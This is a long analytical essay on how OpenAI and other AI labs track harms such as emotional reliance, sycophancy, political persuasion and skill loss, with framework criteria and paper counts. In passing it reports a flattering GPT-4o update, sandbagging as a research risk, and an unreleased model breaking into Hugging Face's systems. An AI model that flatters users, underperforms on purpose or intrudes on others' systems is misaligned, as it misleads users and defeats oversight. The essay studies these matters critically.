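The categories overlap, and OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change the figures considerably. Suppose 1,500 people in a million are in danger, and a detector finds nearly all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about 2,500 people. If the rate of false alarms doubles, it will flag about 3,500, even though nobody's condition has changed. The estimates also don't show how many of these people would have been unwell without ChatGPT. Even so, they gave the company a quantity it could track, rather than only a collection of tragic stories.

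OpenAI also announced that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. The reliance test checks whether a model's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy attachment. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, automated graders judged 97% of the updated GPT-5's replies acceptable, compared with 50% for the August version, which is a 94% drop in failures. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesirable answers. The two comparisons used different conversations and different older models, but the clinicians' result is a reason to treat the 97% figure with caution. Across their reviews of mental health conversations generally, clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

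### How models do now, and what the tests miss

In 2026 the tests moved closer to real conversations. In February, OpenAI announced in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it was simulating long conversations about mental health. In August it published its first dedicated tests of how its models behave toward users under 18. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a public set of tests that more than 80 mental health experts helped develop. It acknowledges that most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies and left a gap in knowledge about more ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report from October, includes this benchmark and tests in which simulated users try to provoke bad answers.

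Outside testers have found a similar pattern in several companies' models. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes an evaluation of six leading models by the company Mpathic. For its suicide test, clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but did worse when the signs of risk were subtle or emerged gradually. OpenAI describes recognising risk that only becomes clear over time as a difficult, long-term challenge. Its work on that problem has so far covered self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance.

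Even a perfect score on these tests would not answer the question in the 2025 studies. A grader can judge whether a reply encourages someone to see their friends, but not whether that person sees them less often after six months. Finding out would require following real users for much longer than 28 days and comparing them with people who used a different version or no chatbot. OpenAI has already shown that it can track emotional cues over three months without reading anyone's messages. It could also randomly assign volunteers to different versions and survey them for a year. Such a study would be slow and expensive, but a lack of suitable methods is not the main obstacle.

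Outsiders would also struggle to tell from a year of published scores whether emotional reliance is falling. OpenAI's safety report of August 2026 compares a new model with recent ones, but warns that scores from earlier reports are generally not comparable because the tests and graders keep changing. Those changes may well be improvements.

### Did the system correct itself?

There is a fair case that OpenAI took flattery and emotional dependence seriously before it faced lawsuits over them. It withdrew HH, the flattering update, before anyone had sued over it, published an unusually candid account of its mistake and promised to let testers' judgement block future launches even when the metrics were good. Its work on attachment had begun in 2024, well before the scandal. In June 2025 its head of safety systems told colleagues about plans to protect vulnerable users, and GPT-5, which was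 less validating than GPT-4o, came out shortly before the Raine lawsuit. Even before ChatGPT, OpenAI had parted ways with Replika, a companion app that used its technology, after its researchers grew worried about emotional dependence.

That earlier episode also weakens the defence, because it shows how long OpenAI had known about the danger. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." The order of events in 2025 is further evidence against the defence. OpenAI removed the obvious flattery within days, after it drew ridicule, but made emotional reliance a standard launch test only in October, after deaths, lawsuits and months of press reports. The promise about testers is welcome but hard to audit, since the public would not normally learn of a launch that they had prevented. Georgetown Law noted in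 July 2025 that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes.

Researchers studied emotional reliance early, as one would expect if companies work on problems within their own products. But this research had no influence on launches until the harm became visible, and on that point the evidence favours the less flattering reading of OpenAI's conduct.

Growth targets probably contributed, but it is unclear how much. Lambert blames a training error and says the people who shape models' behaviour at leading companies were not thinking about user retention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team by April 2025. Both accounts could be right, because the people who trained the model were not the ones who chose which version to release.

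Public pressure also worked against safety at times. Many users found GPT-5 cold and said they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Altman said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could relax some restrictions. That month the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that attached users protested again when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026. This time the company was determined to go ahead, but it had much less to lose, because only about 0.1% of its users still chose the old model each day.

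## How OpenAI decides which risks to track

OpenAI's strictest launch rules did not cover flattery when it released the GPT-4o update. These rules are in its frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and apply to a short list of dangerous abilities. OpenAI introduced the framework in late 2023 and published a second version on 15 April 2025, nine days before the update. That version explains how OpenAI chooses what goes on the list, so readers can check its official reasons for leaving a harm out.

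OpenAI calls the listed abilities *Tracked Categories*. The three categories are biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI promises not to release such a model without sufficient safeguards. A model at the Critical threshold would create an unprecedented danger, and it needs safeguards even during development. An internal committee reviews the test results and advises the company's leaders, who can reject its advice. A committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

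### Five criteria

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI considers an ability relevant only if it meets all five of these criteria:

1. *Plausible*: there is an identifiable chain of causes by which frontier AI could lead to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
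3. *Severe*: a plausible scenario involving the ability would end in severe harm.
4. *Net new*: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers, using tools available without frontier AI, such as those of 2021.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the severe harm immediately, or it would be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

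Severe harm means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published earlier in 2025, influenced these criteria. Meta used four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It covered measurement under plausibility by asking for threat scenarios that it could simulate. OpenAI made measurability a separate requirement and quantified severity.

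A risk must pass every test, so severity cannot make up for slowness. Suppose a product fault kills 500 people a year, in cases that look like ordinary illness, until somebody finds and corrects it. Suppose also that an attack that would kill 10,000 people at once has a 1% chance of happening each year. Over ten years, the fault would kill 5,000 people if nobody corrected it and the attack would kill 1,000 on average, but only the attack could pass the fifth criterion. The usual argument for this priority, that a slow harm leaves time to respond, holds only if someone is looking for the harm.

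### Three harms put through the criteria

The table applies the criteria to three harms. OpenAI has published its overall decisions on biological weapons and persuasion but not a verdict on each criterion, so most entries are inferences from its wording.

| Criterion | Help with a biological weapon | Mass political persuasion | Gradual loss of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
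| Measurable | Yes, indirectly | Yes, indirectly | No |
| Severe | Yes | No, according to OpenAI | Possibly, in money |
| Net new | Yes | Disputed | Partly |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Doubtful | Usually not |

Biological weapons meet all of OpenAI's criteria for a risk to track. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's tests cover five stages, from the idea to the release of the agent, and include questions about fixing problems in the laboratory. The tests measure knowledge and skill rather than attacks, so they measure even this risk indirectly. OpenAI adds slower checks, such as laboratory studies, when it needs more evidence.

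Persuasion fails mainly on severity. The definition counts deaths, injuries and financial losses, and a campaign that manipulated voters into electing a different government might cause none of these directly. It could still lead to mass violence, as hate speech on Facebook did in Myanmar. The fifth criterion is also a problem because changed opinions can fade and opponents can respond, although an election result usually stands for years.

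Whether AI persuasion is net new depends on what it is compared with. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment in which 5,267 people either talked with a chatbot, watched a 30-to-60-second campaign advertisement or saw something unrelated. Across three political issues, the experiment found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the advertisement. But campaigns have never been able to hold a separate conversation with every voter at low cost, and OpenAI mentions both scale and cost in its criterion.

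Loss of skill could be severe by OpenAI's definition. If it cost 100 million workers $300 a year each, the total damage would pass $200 billion in the seventh year. But loss of skill fails the measurability criterion because testing a model alone would not reveal it. Two equally capable models could have opposite effects on students' skills if only one encouraged them to try a problem first. Loss of skill would probably fail the fifth criterion too, since people can usually retrain, so OpenAI would probably not track it even if it could be measured perfectly. The exception would be if a profession had stopped training beginners and could no longer recover.

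### Persuasion leaves the list

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk from 2023 until 2025, when it removed the category. It explained that many of the challenges needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, citing its definition of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) lists three ways the company would address persuasion instead: the Model Spec (its published rules for model behaviour), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence campaigns.

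OpenAI created a second list, *Research Categories*, for abilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. It promises to develop threat scenarios and better tests for them. The list includes a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, and *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. If poor measurement had been the only problem with persuasion, it would have fit naturally on this list. OpenAI did not claim that persuasion was impossible to measure, and it left persuasion off the list, though it said it would continue to study its models' persuasive abilities elsewhere.

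Self-improvement also seems to have met the severity criterion more easily. OpenAI tracks models that could speed up AI research because a rapid rise in abilities could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". This is a vaguer path to harm than the one from propaganda to a massacre. There is a stronger case that self-improvement is a new risk, though, and OpenAI can measure it against its own pace of research. At the Critical threshold, for example, a model would produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

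Critics objected at once. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, argued that the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that helps people detect AI fakes, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might downgrade risks just as their models were getting closer to posing them. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risks, and warned that its list of changes was incomplete.

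An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the decision. The researcher considered terms of service a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, which is hard to test before a launch and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon. Persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT had found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. The critics offered no direct evidence that OpenAI had acted to protect revenue.

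### Could anyone measure persuasion?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues were already running the largest test of the measurement problem, published as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Their three experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 AI models and then rated the statement again. The researchers had told the models to argue for a position on one of 707 issues, and they compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

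The method distinguished well between models. The March 27, 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, this increase was larger than they would expect from training a model with 100 times as much computing power. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower in the later version. OpenAI still tracked persuasion in March 2025, so tracking it had not prevented the increase.

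A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained after a month. Models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, but this made some of them less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point.

Such trials are slower than the automated tests that OpenAI wants for its frequent releases, but they need not be very expensive. Suppose opinions within each group have a standard deviation of 25 points, and 1,000 people talk with each of two versions. The standard error of the difference is then

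25 × √(2/1,000) ≈ 1.1 points

so a gap of 3.5 points would be easy to detect. The conversations in the study lasted nine minutes on average, and 2,000 of them would take 300 hours of participants' time. That is a small expense for a company of OpenAI's size, though a test that covered many countries and topics would cost more.

It is less clear whether the results "closely track" a severe harm, as OpenAI's criterion requires. The participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with a chatbot. A shift in someone's opinion also falls far short of a stolen election. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) narrowed this gap a little by measuring whether people signed real British petitions or gave money, rather than only what they thought. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion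 Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in the same experiment. A company can therefore measure persuasion in a launch test by repeating the same trial on each new model. The link between the score and the harm is uncertain, as it is for biological weapons.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scoring system to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn of a conversation. With its help, a small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. If a propagandist can get the same effect from a free model, OpenAI would achieve little by holding back its own. This finding supports OpenAI's view that society has to deal with persuasion as a whole, but it is also an argument for publishing test results, so that others know what to prepare for.

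### Manipulation returns without a test

OpenAI returned to the subject a year later because of new laws. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When Goldman and Kahn wrote their article, some members of the European Parliament were complaining that the latest draft of the code had made tests for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final code names four systemic risks that companies must assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

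OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including interference in elections and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. This is close to the risk it had removed from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier. In its announcement of the new document (2026), the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI now has two frameworks, and manipulation appears only in the one it wrote to comply with the law.

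The new framework sets a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. The dollar threshold is at least a hundred times lower. But the "single incident" requirement would still exclude loss of skill, however much it cost.

The document describes three tiers of ability, with examples, for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. A model in the second tier for cyber offence, for instance, can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target by itself. OpenAI says it is in the early stages of developing a way to assess manipulation, and believes that monitoring after launch may work better than testing before it. But OpenAI also calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory and wrote them anyway, so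 inexperience does not explain why manipulation has none.

In principle, manipulation could still stop a launch, because a general rule in the document forbids releasing a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable. But without a test or threshold for manipulation, it is hard to see what would lead anyone to apply the rule. The new category therefore looks rather like symbolic compliance, at least for now.

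Monitoring has advantages against organised campaigns, because the danger depends on who uses a model and how far the material spreads, and no test before launch can show either. OpenAI is less likely to notice a model that slants its ordinary answers, because there would be no suspicious account to investigate.

### Google's threshold

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks. According to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and so cause harm on a severe scale. A Google representative told Axios that month that the company had already developed tests with human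 participants.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine such studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers instructed a model to manipulate people on subjects such as investments and dietary supplements. They recorded whether it changed minds and behaviour, and how often it used manipulative tactics with and without being told to. Google used these methods to test its model Gemini 3 Pro. The models were least effective on health, and success on one subject did not predict success on another. A company would therefore need to test several subjects, because a reassuring score on one might not hold for the others.

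The table compares how the frameworks treat manipulation.

| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Google's Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own category | No | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold | None | None | One, exploratory |
| Specific test before launch | None | None | Yes |
| Could stop a launch | No | Only under a general rule | Yes |

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an internal review before the public release of any model that reaches the manipulation threshold, along with a written argument that the model is safe enough. Google has not published a number for the threshold and decides for itself what "substantially" means in it. In April 2026, Google added earlier warning levels for some risks, but not for manipulation. It also argues that the "lower velocity of harm" from manipulation is a reason against costly security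 measures, but still recommends the same level of security as for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Both companies therefore consider how quickly a harm happens, but OpenAI uses speed as a criterion that can exclude a risk, while Google uses it only to argue about how much protection is needed. Google's example also weakens the claim that manipulation is too new or too vague to test for before launch.

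Google's framework mentions structural risks as well, but only those that could follow from models accelerating AI research. It has no threshold for effects on jobs or skills.

### Catastrophes nobody has seen

These frameworks are the best evidence against the idea that AI companies attend only to visible harms. OpenAI writes that new dangers may require significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". A company that cared only about its short-term reputation would have little reason to prepare for such harms.

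This caution has also delayed some of OpenAI's training and raised its computing costs. On 7 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. The company's largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold, and monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold.

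Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune reports that Astra was not involved. OpenAI said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, but that the incident had shown how urgent they were. Some of the pauses began immediately after the break-in. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework had already required it to halt development at the Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards, but the break-in probably made the response stronger than the rule alone would have.

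The work on catastrophes is weaker evidence against a pull toward measurable harms, because the framework tracks a risk only if suitable tests exist. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from the tracked list to the research list, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. The lack of a test was not the only reason, since OpenAI also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting the material for a bomb. The company promised further research and continued to train its models to refuse dangerous requests, but despite their severity, nuclear risks have no threshold that could stop a model's launch.

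OpenAI's main defence of its criteria is that a high bar keeps attention on the worst outcomes. According to the framework, the company's other safety work deals with many harms below the bar. The argument for a high bar is strong. If every social problem could delay a launch, the committee that reviews models would have less time for the few risks that might kill thousands of people, and executives might start to treat its warnings as routine.

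The argument depends on how well the other policies work. The Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering update, so it is not a substitute for a launch test. The high bar also justifies only the severity criterion. A company worried about the worst outcomes has good reason to exclude small harms, but not to exclude large ones because they are slow or hard to measure. OpenAI's research list is a reasonable compromise for those, since the company gives money and staff to work on the listed risks but doesn't have to delay a launch over them. In 2025 OpenAI put neither persuasion nor loss of skill on the list.

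The criteria may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes it has described concern monitoring, security and keeping models under human control during training. They would make the company more careful about the risks it already tracks, but OpenAI has not said whether it will change how it chooses which risks to track.

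## What company papers and model reports cover

OpenAI's criteria explain why it left persuasion and loss of skill off its list. To learn whether AI companies in general neglect such harms, several research teams have counted the scientific papers companies publish and the reports that accompany new models. Anyone can read these publications, and universities publish research too, so the companies can be compared with researchers who have no product to sell. Publications are still an imperfect record of what safety teams do.

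### Mostly work before release

One of these counts, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The researchers used keywords and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which they sorted into eight categories: testing and evaluation; alignment, which means making models behave as people intend; risks after release; ethics and bias; the safety of AI agents; interpretability, or explaining how models reach their answers; policy; and privacy and security.

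The researchers divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper. Safety made up a larger share of the companies' output (about a sixth) than of the universities' (about an eighth). But the companies' safety work increasingly went into alignment and testing, most of which happens before release, while universities came to do most of the work on ethics and bias. A rough sorting by two language models suggested that only 15% to 35% of the papers on testing dealt substantively with what happens after release, and the share was about the same at companies and universities.

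A smaller study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), classified 80 technical papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Delaney, Guest and Williams work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They found that 39% of the papers were about better ways to train models on human feedback, 24% about interpretability, 13% about making models reliable in unusual situations and 11% about testing for dangerous abilities. None was mainly about accidents that arise when several AI systems interact. The study excluded work on models already in use and on the wider systems around them, so it cannot show whether companies neglected diffuse or structural harms.

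Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company stood to gain from each kind of research in reputation, regulatory compliance and product usefulness, which helps to test the incentive argument. Research on human feedback benefits all three, since it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to say something offensive or illegal. Research on interacting systems does little for reputation or compliance. If several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear whom to blame, so no single company's reputation is at much risk.

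Commercial incentives explain interpretability research less well. It accounted for almost a quarter of the papers, although few customers notice it and its benefits to the business are indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that it may help with hiring, or that it may reflect the values and history of Anthropic, which wrote most of the interpretability papers. Anthropic also pioneered the study of models that researchers deliberately train to deceive, even though such work could alarm the public and encourage regulation. Both examples suggest that employees' concerns can outweigh a company's incentives, at least for harms that might be catastrophic.

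### What the 4% is a share of

The best-known figure from these counts is that only 4% of company papers deal with high-stakes uses and risks, compared with 6% of university papers. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight subjects, such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. After dividing credit among institutions, they found 67 matching papers out of 1,527 from the companies and 217 out of 3,578 from the universities.

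The denominator is therefore all generative AI papers, including those on making models faster or cheaper, and not just the 1,178 safety papers. The researchers' summary, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), also gives the figure as a share of generative AI papers. Many of the matching papers were not about safety. Only 26% of those on medicine and 18% of those on finance met the study's definition of safety research.

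A rough estimate from the published figures is that the eight subjects make up about 12% of companies' safety papers and 19% of universities'. This assumes that, within each subject, safety papers are the same proportion of company papers as of university papers. The estimate makes the companies' neglect of these subjects look less extreme, though their share is still lower.

However, the subjects differ a great deal. The table gives papers per 1,000 so that the larger number of university papers does not distort the comparison.

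| Subject of the paper | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap. Without those two topics, both groups would have a share of about 3%. Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington have medical schools, whose staff would write about hospitals regardless of their views on AI safety, so the difference in medicine is weak evidence about the companies' priorities. The difference in misinformation is harder to explain by something other than those priorities.

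Companies published twice as often as universities on accuracy, where errors make a product worse and customers notice them. This fits the incentive argument. But companies published about as often as universities on persuasion and flattery, which does not fit the idea that they avoid embarrassing subjects. The numbers here are very small, about 6 company papers and 16 university papers, and none of these papers covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

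### Ten papers among 18,000

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) covers addiction and loss of skill. The researchers, both at the University of Copenhagen, searched the documents that accompanied nearly 30 versions of AI models between 2022 and 2025. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek. The search terms included "deskill", "offload", "over-reliance" and "dopamine", and the researchers read each match to check that the term was used in the relevant sense. To count, a document needed only to discuss a harm, report testing for it or state an intention to reduce it.

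Even by this generous standard, the companies said little about addiction or loss of skill. They covered discrimination and hate speech from the beginning and gave more attention to cyberattacks and weapons in the last two years. However, the newest OpenAI document in the search was the August 2025 report on GPT-5, published two months before the company made emotional reliance a standard safety test. A search that included 2026 would presumably find more.

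Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the main technical AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 were about safety, but only 10 of these were about threats to thinking or mental health. From 2022 to 2025, they found no papers on loss of skill and two on addiction, one of which proposed a way for online platforms to suggest breaks to their users.

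The researchers offer five explanations:

- *Regulation*: companies have to obey laws on matters such as discrimination and illegal content.
- *Commercial incentives*: companies want products that people find useful, trustworthy and comfortable to use.
- *Tangibility*: anyone can point to a violent sentence on a screen, but not to the early stages of a mental health problem.
- *Easy progress*: researchers who need to publish prefer problems where they can expect results quickly.
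- *Industry influence*: companies have the money, computers and talent, so universities tend to follow their agenda.

All five explanations are plausible, and two apply to universities even without industry influence. But Chalkidis and Søgaard say in a footnote that the list is "heavily based on our perception". They counted papers but did not test why people wrote them.

### What counting papers misses

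Paper counts don't reliably measure effort. One paper might take two people a month and another might take fifty people a year, and staff who spend their time answering reports of harm may never write one. In *IAPS*, a discussion of the 80-paper study, Stein-Perlman (2024) calls counting papers crude because it ignores their quality and sometimes misses valuable work in other forms. For example, OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis as a web post, and much of the companies' research on jobs and society also appears as web posts.

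The searches also miss papers. In the same discussion, Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, said the study had left out about half of the company's interpretability research from the period. Oscar Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had no search term in the title and no link on the company's website. An error in the computer code also excluded papers from the first version of IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, which is why its summary gives a total of 61. Correcting the error added 19 papers, or nearly a third, so small differences between categories mean very little.

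The choice of search terms matters at least as much. Strauss and colleagues identified medical papers by words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so they would have missed one that mentioned only patients and diagnoses. Chalkidis and Søgaard's published list includes neither "sycophancy" nor "loneliness". They had too many conference papers to check the matches by hand, so they used narrower terms for those papers and probably missed more. They regard their results as a guide to general trends rather than a complete census.

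Research on loss of skill often appears outside technical conferences. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a survey of more than 300 office workers, published at a human-computer interaction conference, and a study in a Lancet journal of doctors who became worse at colonoscopies after regular use of AI. Their count, which covers technical conferences, includes neither. The gap at those conferences still matters because the people who train models publish there.

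Finally, companies do not publish all their research. Delaney and colleagues think this is especially common for work on defending models against attack, since publishing it could help attackers. Strauss and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had slowed its publications to stay ahead of competitors. Companies may also withhold findings that make their products look bad. Facebook staff studied polarisation and executives saw the results, but the studies would not have appeared in any count of conference papers. Few published papers on a harm can therefore mean that little research was done or that the company withheld it.

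### Why universities show a similar gap

University researchers also publish little on the harms of everyday use, even though they lose no revenue if a chatbot turns out to be addictive, so corporate incentives cannot be the whole explanation.

Difficulty in measuring some harms affects both company and university researchers, and as an explanation it is largely compatible with the incentive argument. In the two-task model, people put less effort into a poorly measured task because their rewards depend on the measure, and this can happen to anyone whose employer rewards results. A young academic who needs three papers before applying for a job has good reason to avoid a five-year study of whether office workers are losing their skills. On this view, the gap at universities would be expected if their staff face much the same pressure as a company's safety team, without the commercial motive.

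Publication habits may also contribute. Khan, Minkkinen and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI Governance*, compared academic work on how organisations govern AI with reports and other writing outside academic journals. The academic work emphasised principles and governance before release more, while the other writing more often dealt with oversight after release. If the same is true of safety research in general, counting only papers will make work after release look rarer than it is.

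There is some evidence that industry influences universities. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each received far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which has 13,000 citations, seems to be missing from the data, but including it would only increase the companies' lead. However, Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers written jointly by company and university researchers, so any influence must work mainly in other ways, such as funding, hiring or imitation.

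Universities are also a poor control group, because they depend on the companies for evidence. Only the companies can see how millions of people use their products over months. Outsiders can test a public model for biased answers, but to study its users they must recruit volunteers or rely on the few chat logs that have become public. If companies do not share their usage data, their incentives could also reduce university research and contribute to the similar gap there.

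Strauss and colleagues favour a mixture of causes. They say in the abstract of the journal version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), that commercial imperatives and concerns about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) have taken precedence. The second cause is a version of the severity defence, though they are plainly unsympathetic to it and call it an ideology in the earlier version. People who believe that advanced AI could kill everyone have a reason to study models before release even if doing so isn't profitable. The counts cannot show how many researchers chose their subject for that reason.

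### A harm that companies had already measured

The reports that companies publish with new models give better evidence about incentives. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports from companies and other developers. They scored each report on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 (no mention) to 3 (a detailed evaluation). They also interviewed ten people who develop models or oversee that work.

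Environmental impact is a useful case because developers can measure it and used to report it. The average score for reporting it was 2 or more in the second and third quarters of 2022, but only 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Meta averaged 2.75 across its models, which shows that a large company can report this information, while OpenAI averaged 0.29 and Anthropic zero. An interviewee at a company called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies kept quiet to avoid looking bad. There are other obstacles. Some cloud providers will not reveal where their data centres are, which makes measurement harder, and competitors might use energy figures to work out how much computing power a model needed. But measurement can hardly have become so much harder in three years, so the fall looks much more like a change in what companies wanted to disclose.

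Offensive and otherwise sensitive content received the most consistent coverage. Interviewees said this was because it can embarrass a company and is easier to measure than most social harms. Only 8% of the reports mentioned the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Reuel and colleagues attribute that gap, like the one in privacy, largely to a lack of reliable methods. Outsiders hardly covered moderators' conditions either, and they would need the companies' records to do so.

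Academic developers scored only slightly higher than companies overall, averaging 0.77 against 0.56 on a scale that goes up to 3. Both scores are poor, although academic and non-profit developers reported environmental impacts in more detail than companies did. Commercial incentives may therefore explain only some of the gaps in reporting.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Companies hold the most useful data. An auditor could record how many staff hours and how much computing power each company spent on each harm, and list the studies it finished but did not publish. The list will contain many studies of addiction, loss of skill and similar harms if companies do this research but hide it, and as few as the published record if incentives affect which research they choose to do.

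A good new public test for a harm such as emotional dependence would offer another way to separate the causes. If poor measurement was the obstacle, papers on that harm should become more common at both companies and universities. If companies were avoiding the subject, most of the increase should come from universities. The test would have to come from outside the companies, because a company that built its own would already have shown interest in the subject.

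Companies could test how much depends on access by giving anonymised usage records to some university teams, chosen by lot from those that applied. If these teams then published more on harms after release than the unsuccessful applicants, lack of data was part of the problem. Strauss and colleagues propose a permanent system of this kind, with more access for accredited auditors than for ordinary academics and legal protection for companies that take part. A similar comparison, between researchers who narrowly won a company grant and those who narrowly missed one, could test industry influence. Publication habits are the easiest explanation to check, since it would be enough to repeat the counts in medical and psychology journals and in the companies' own web posts.

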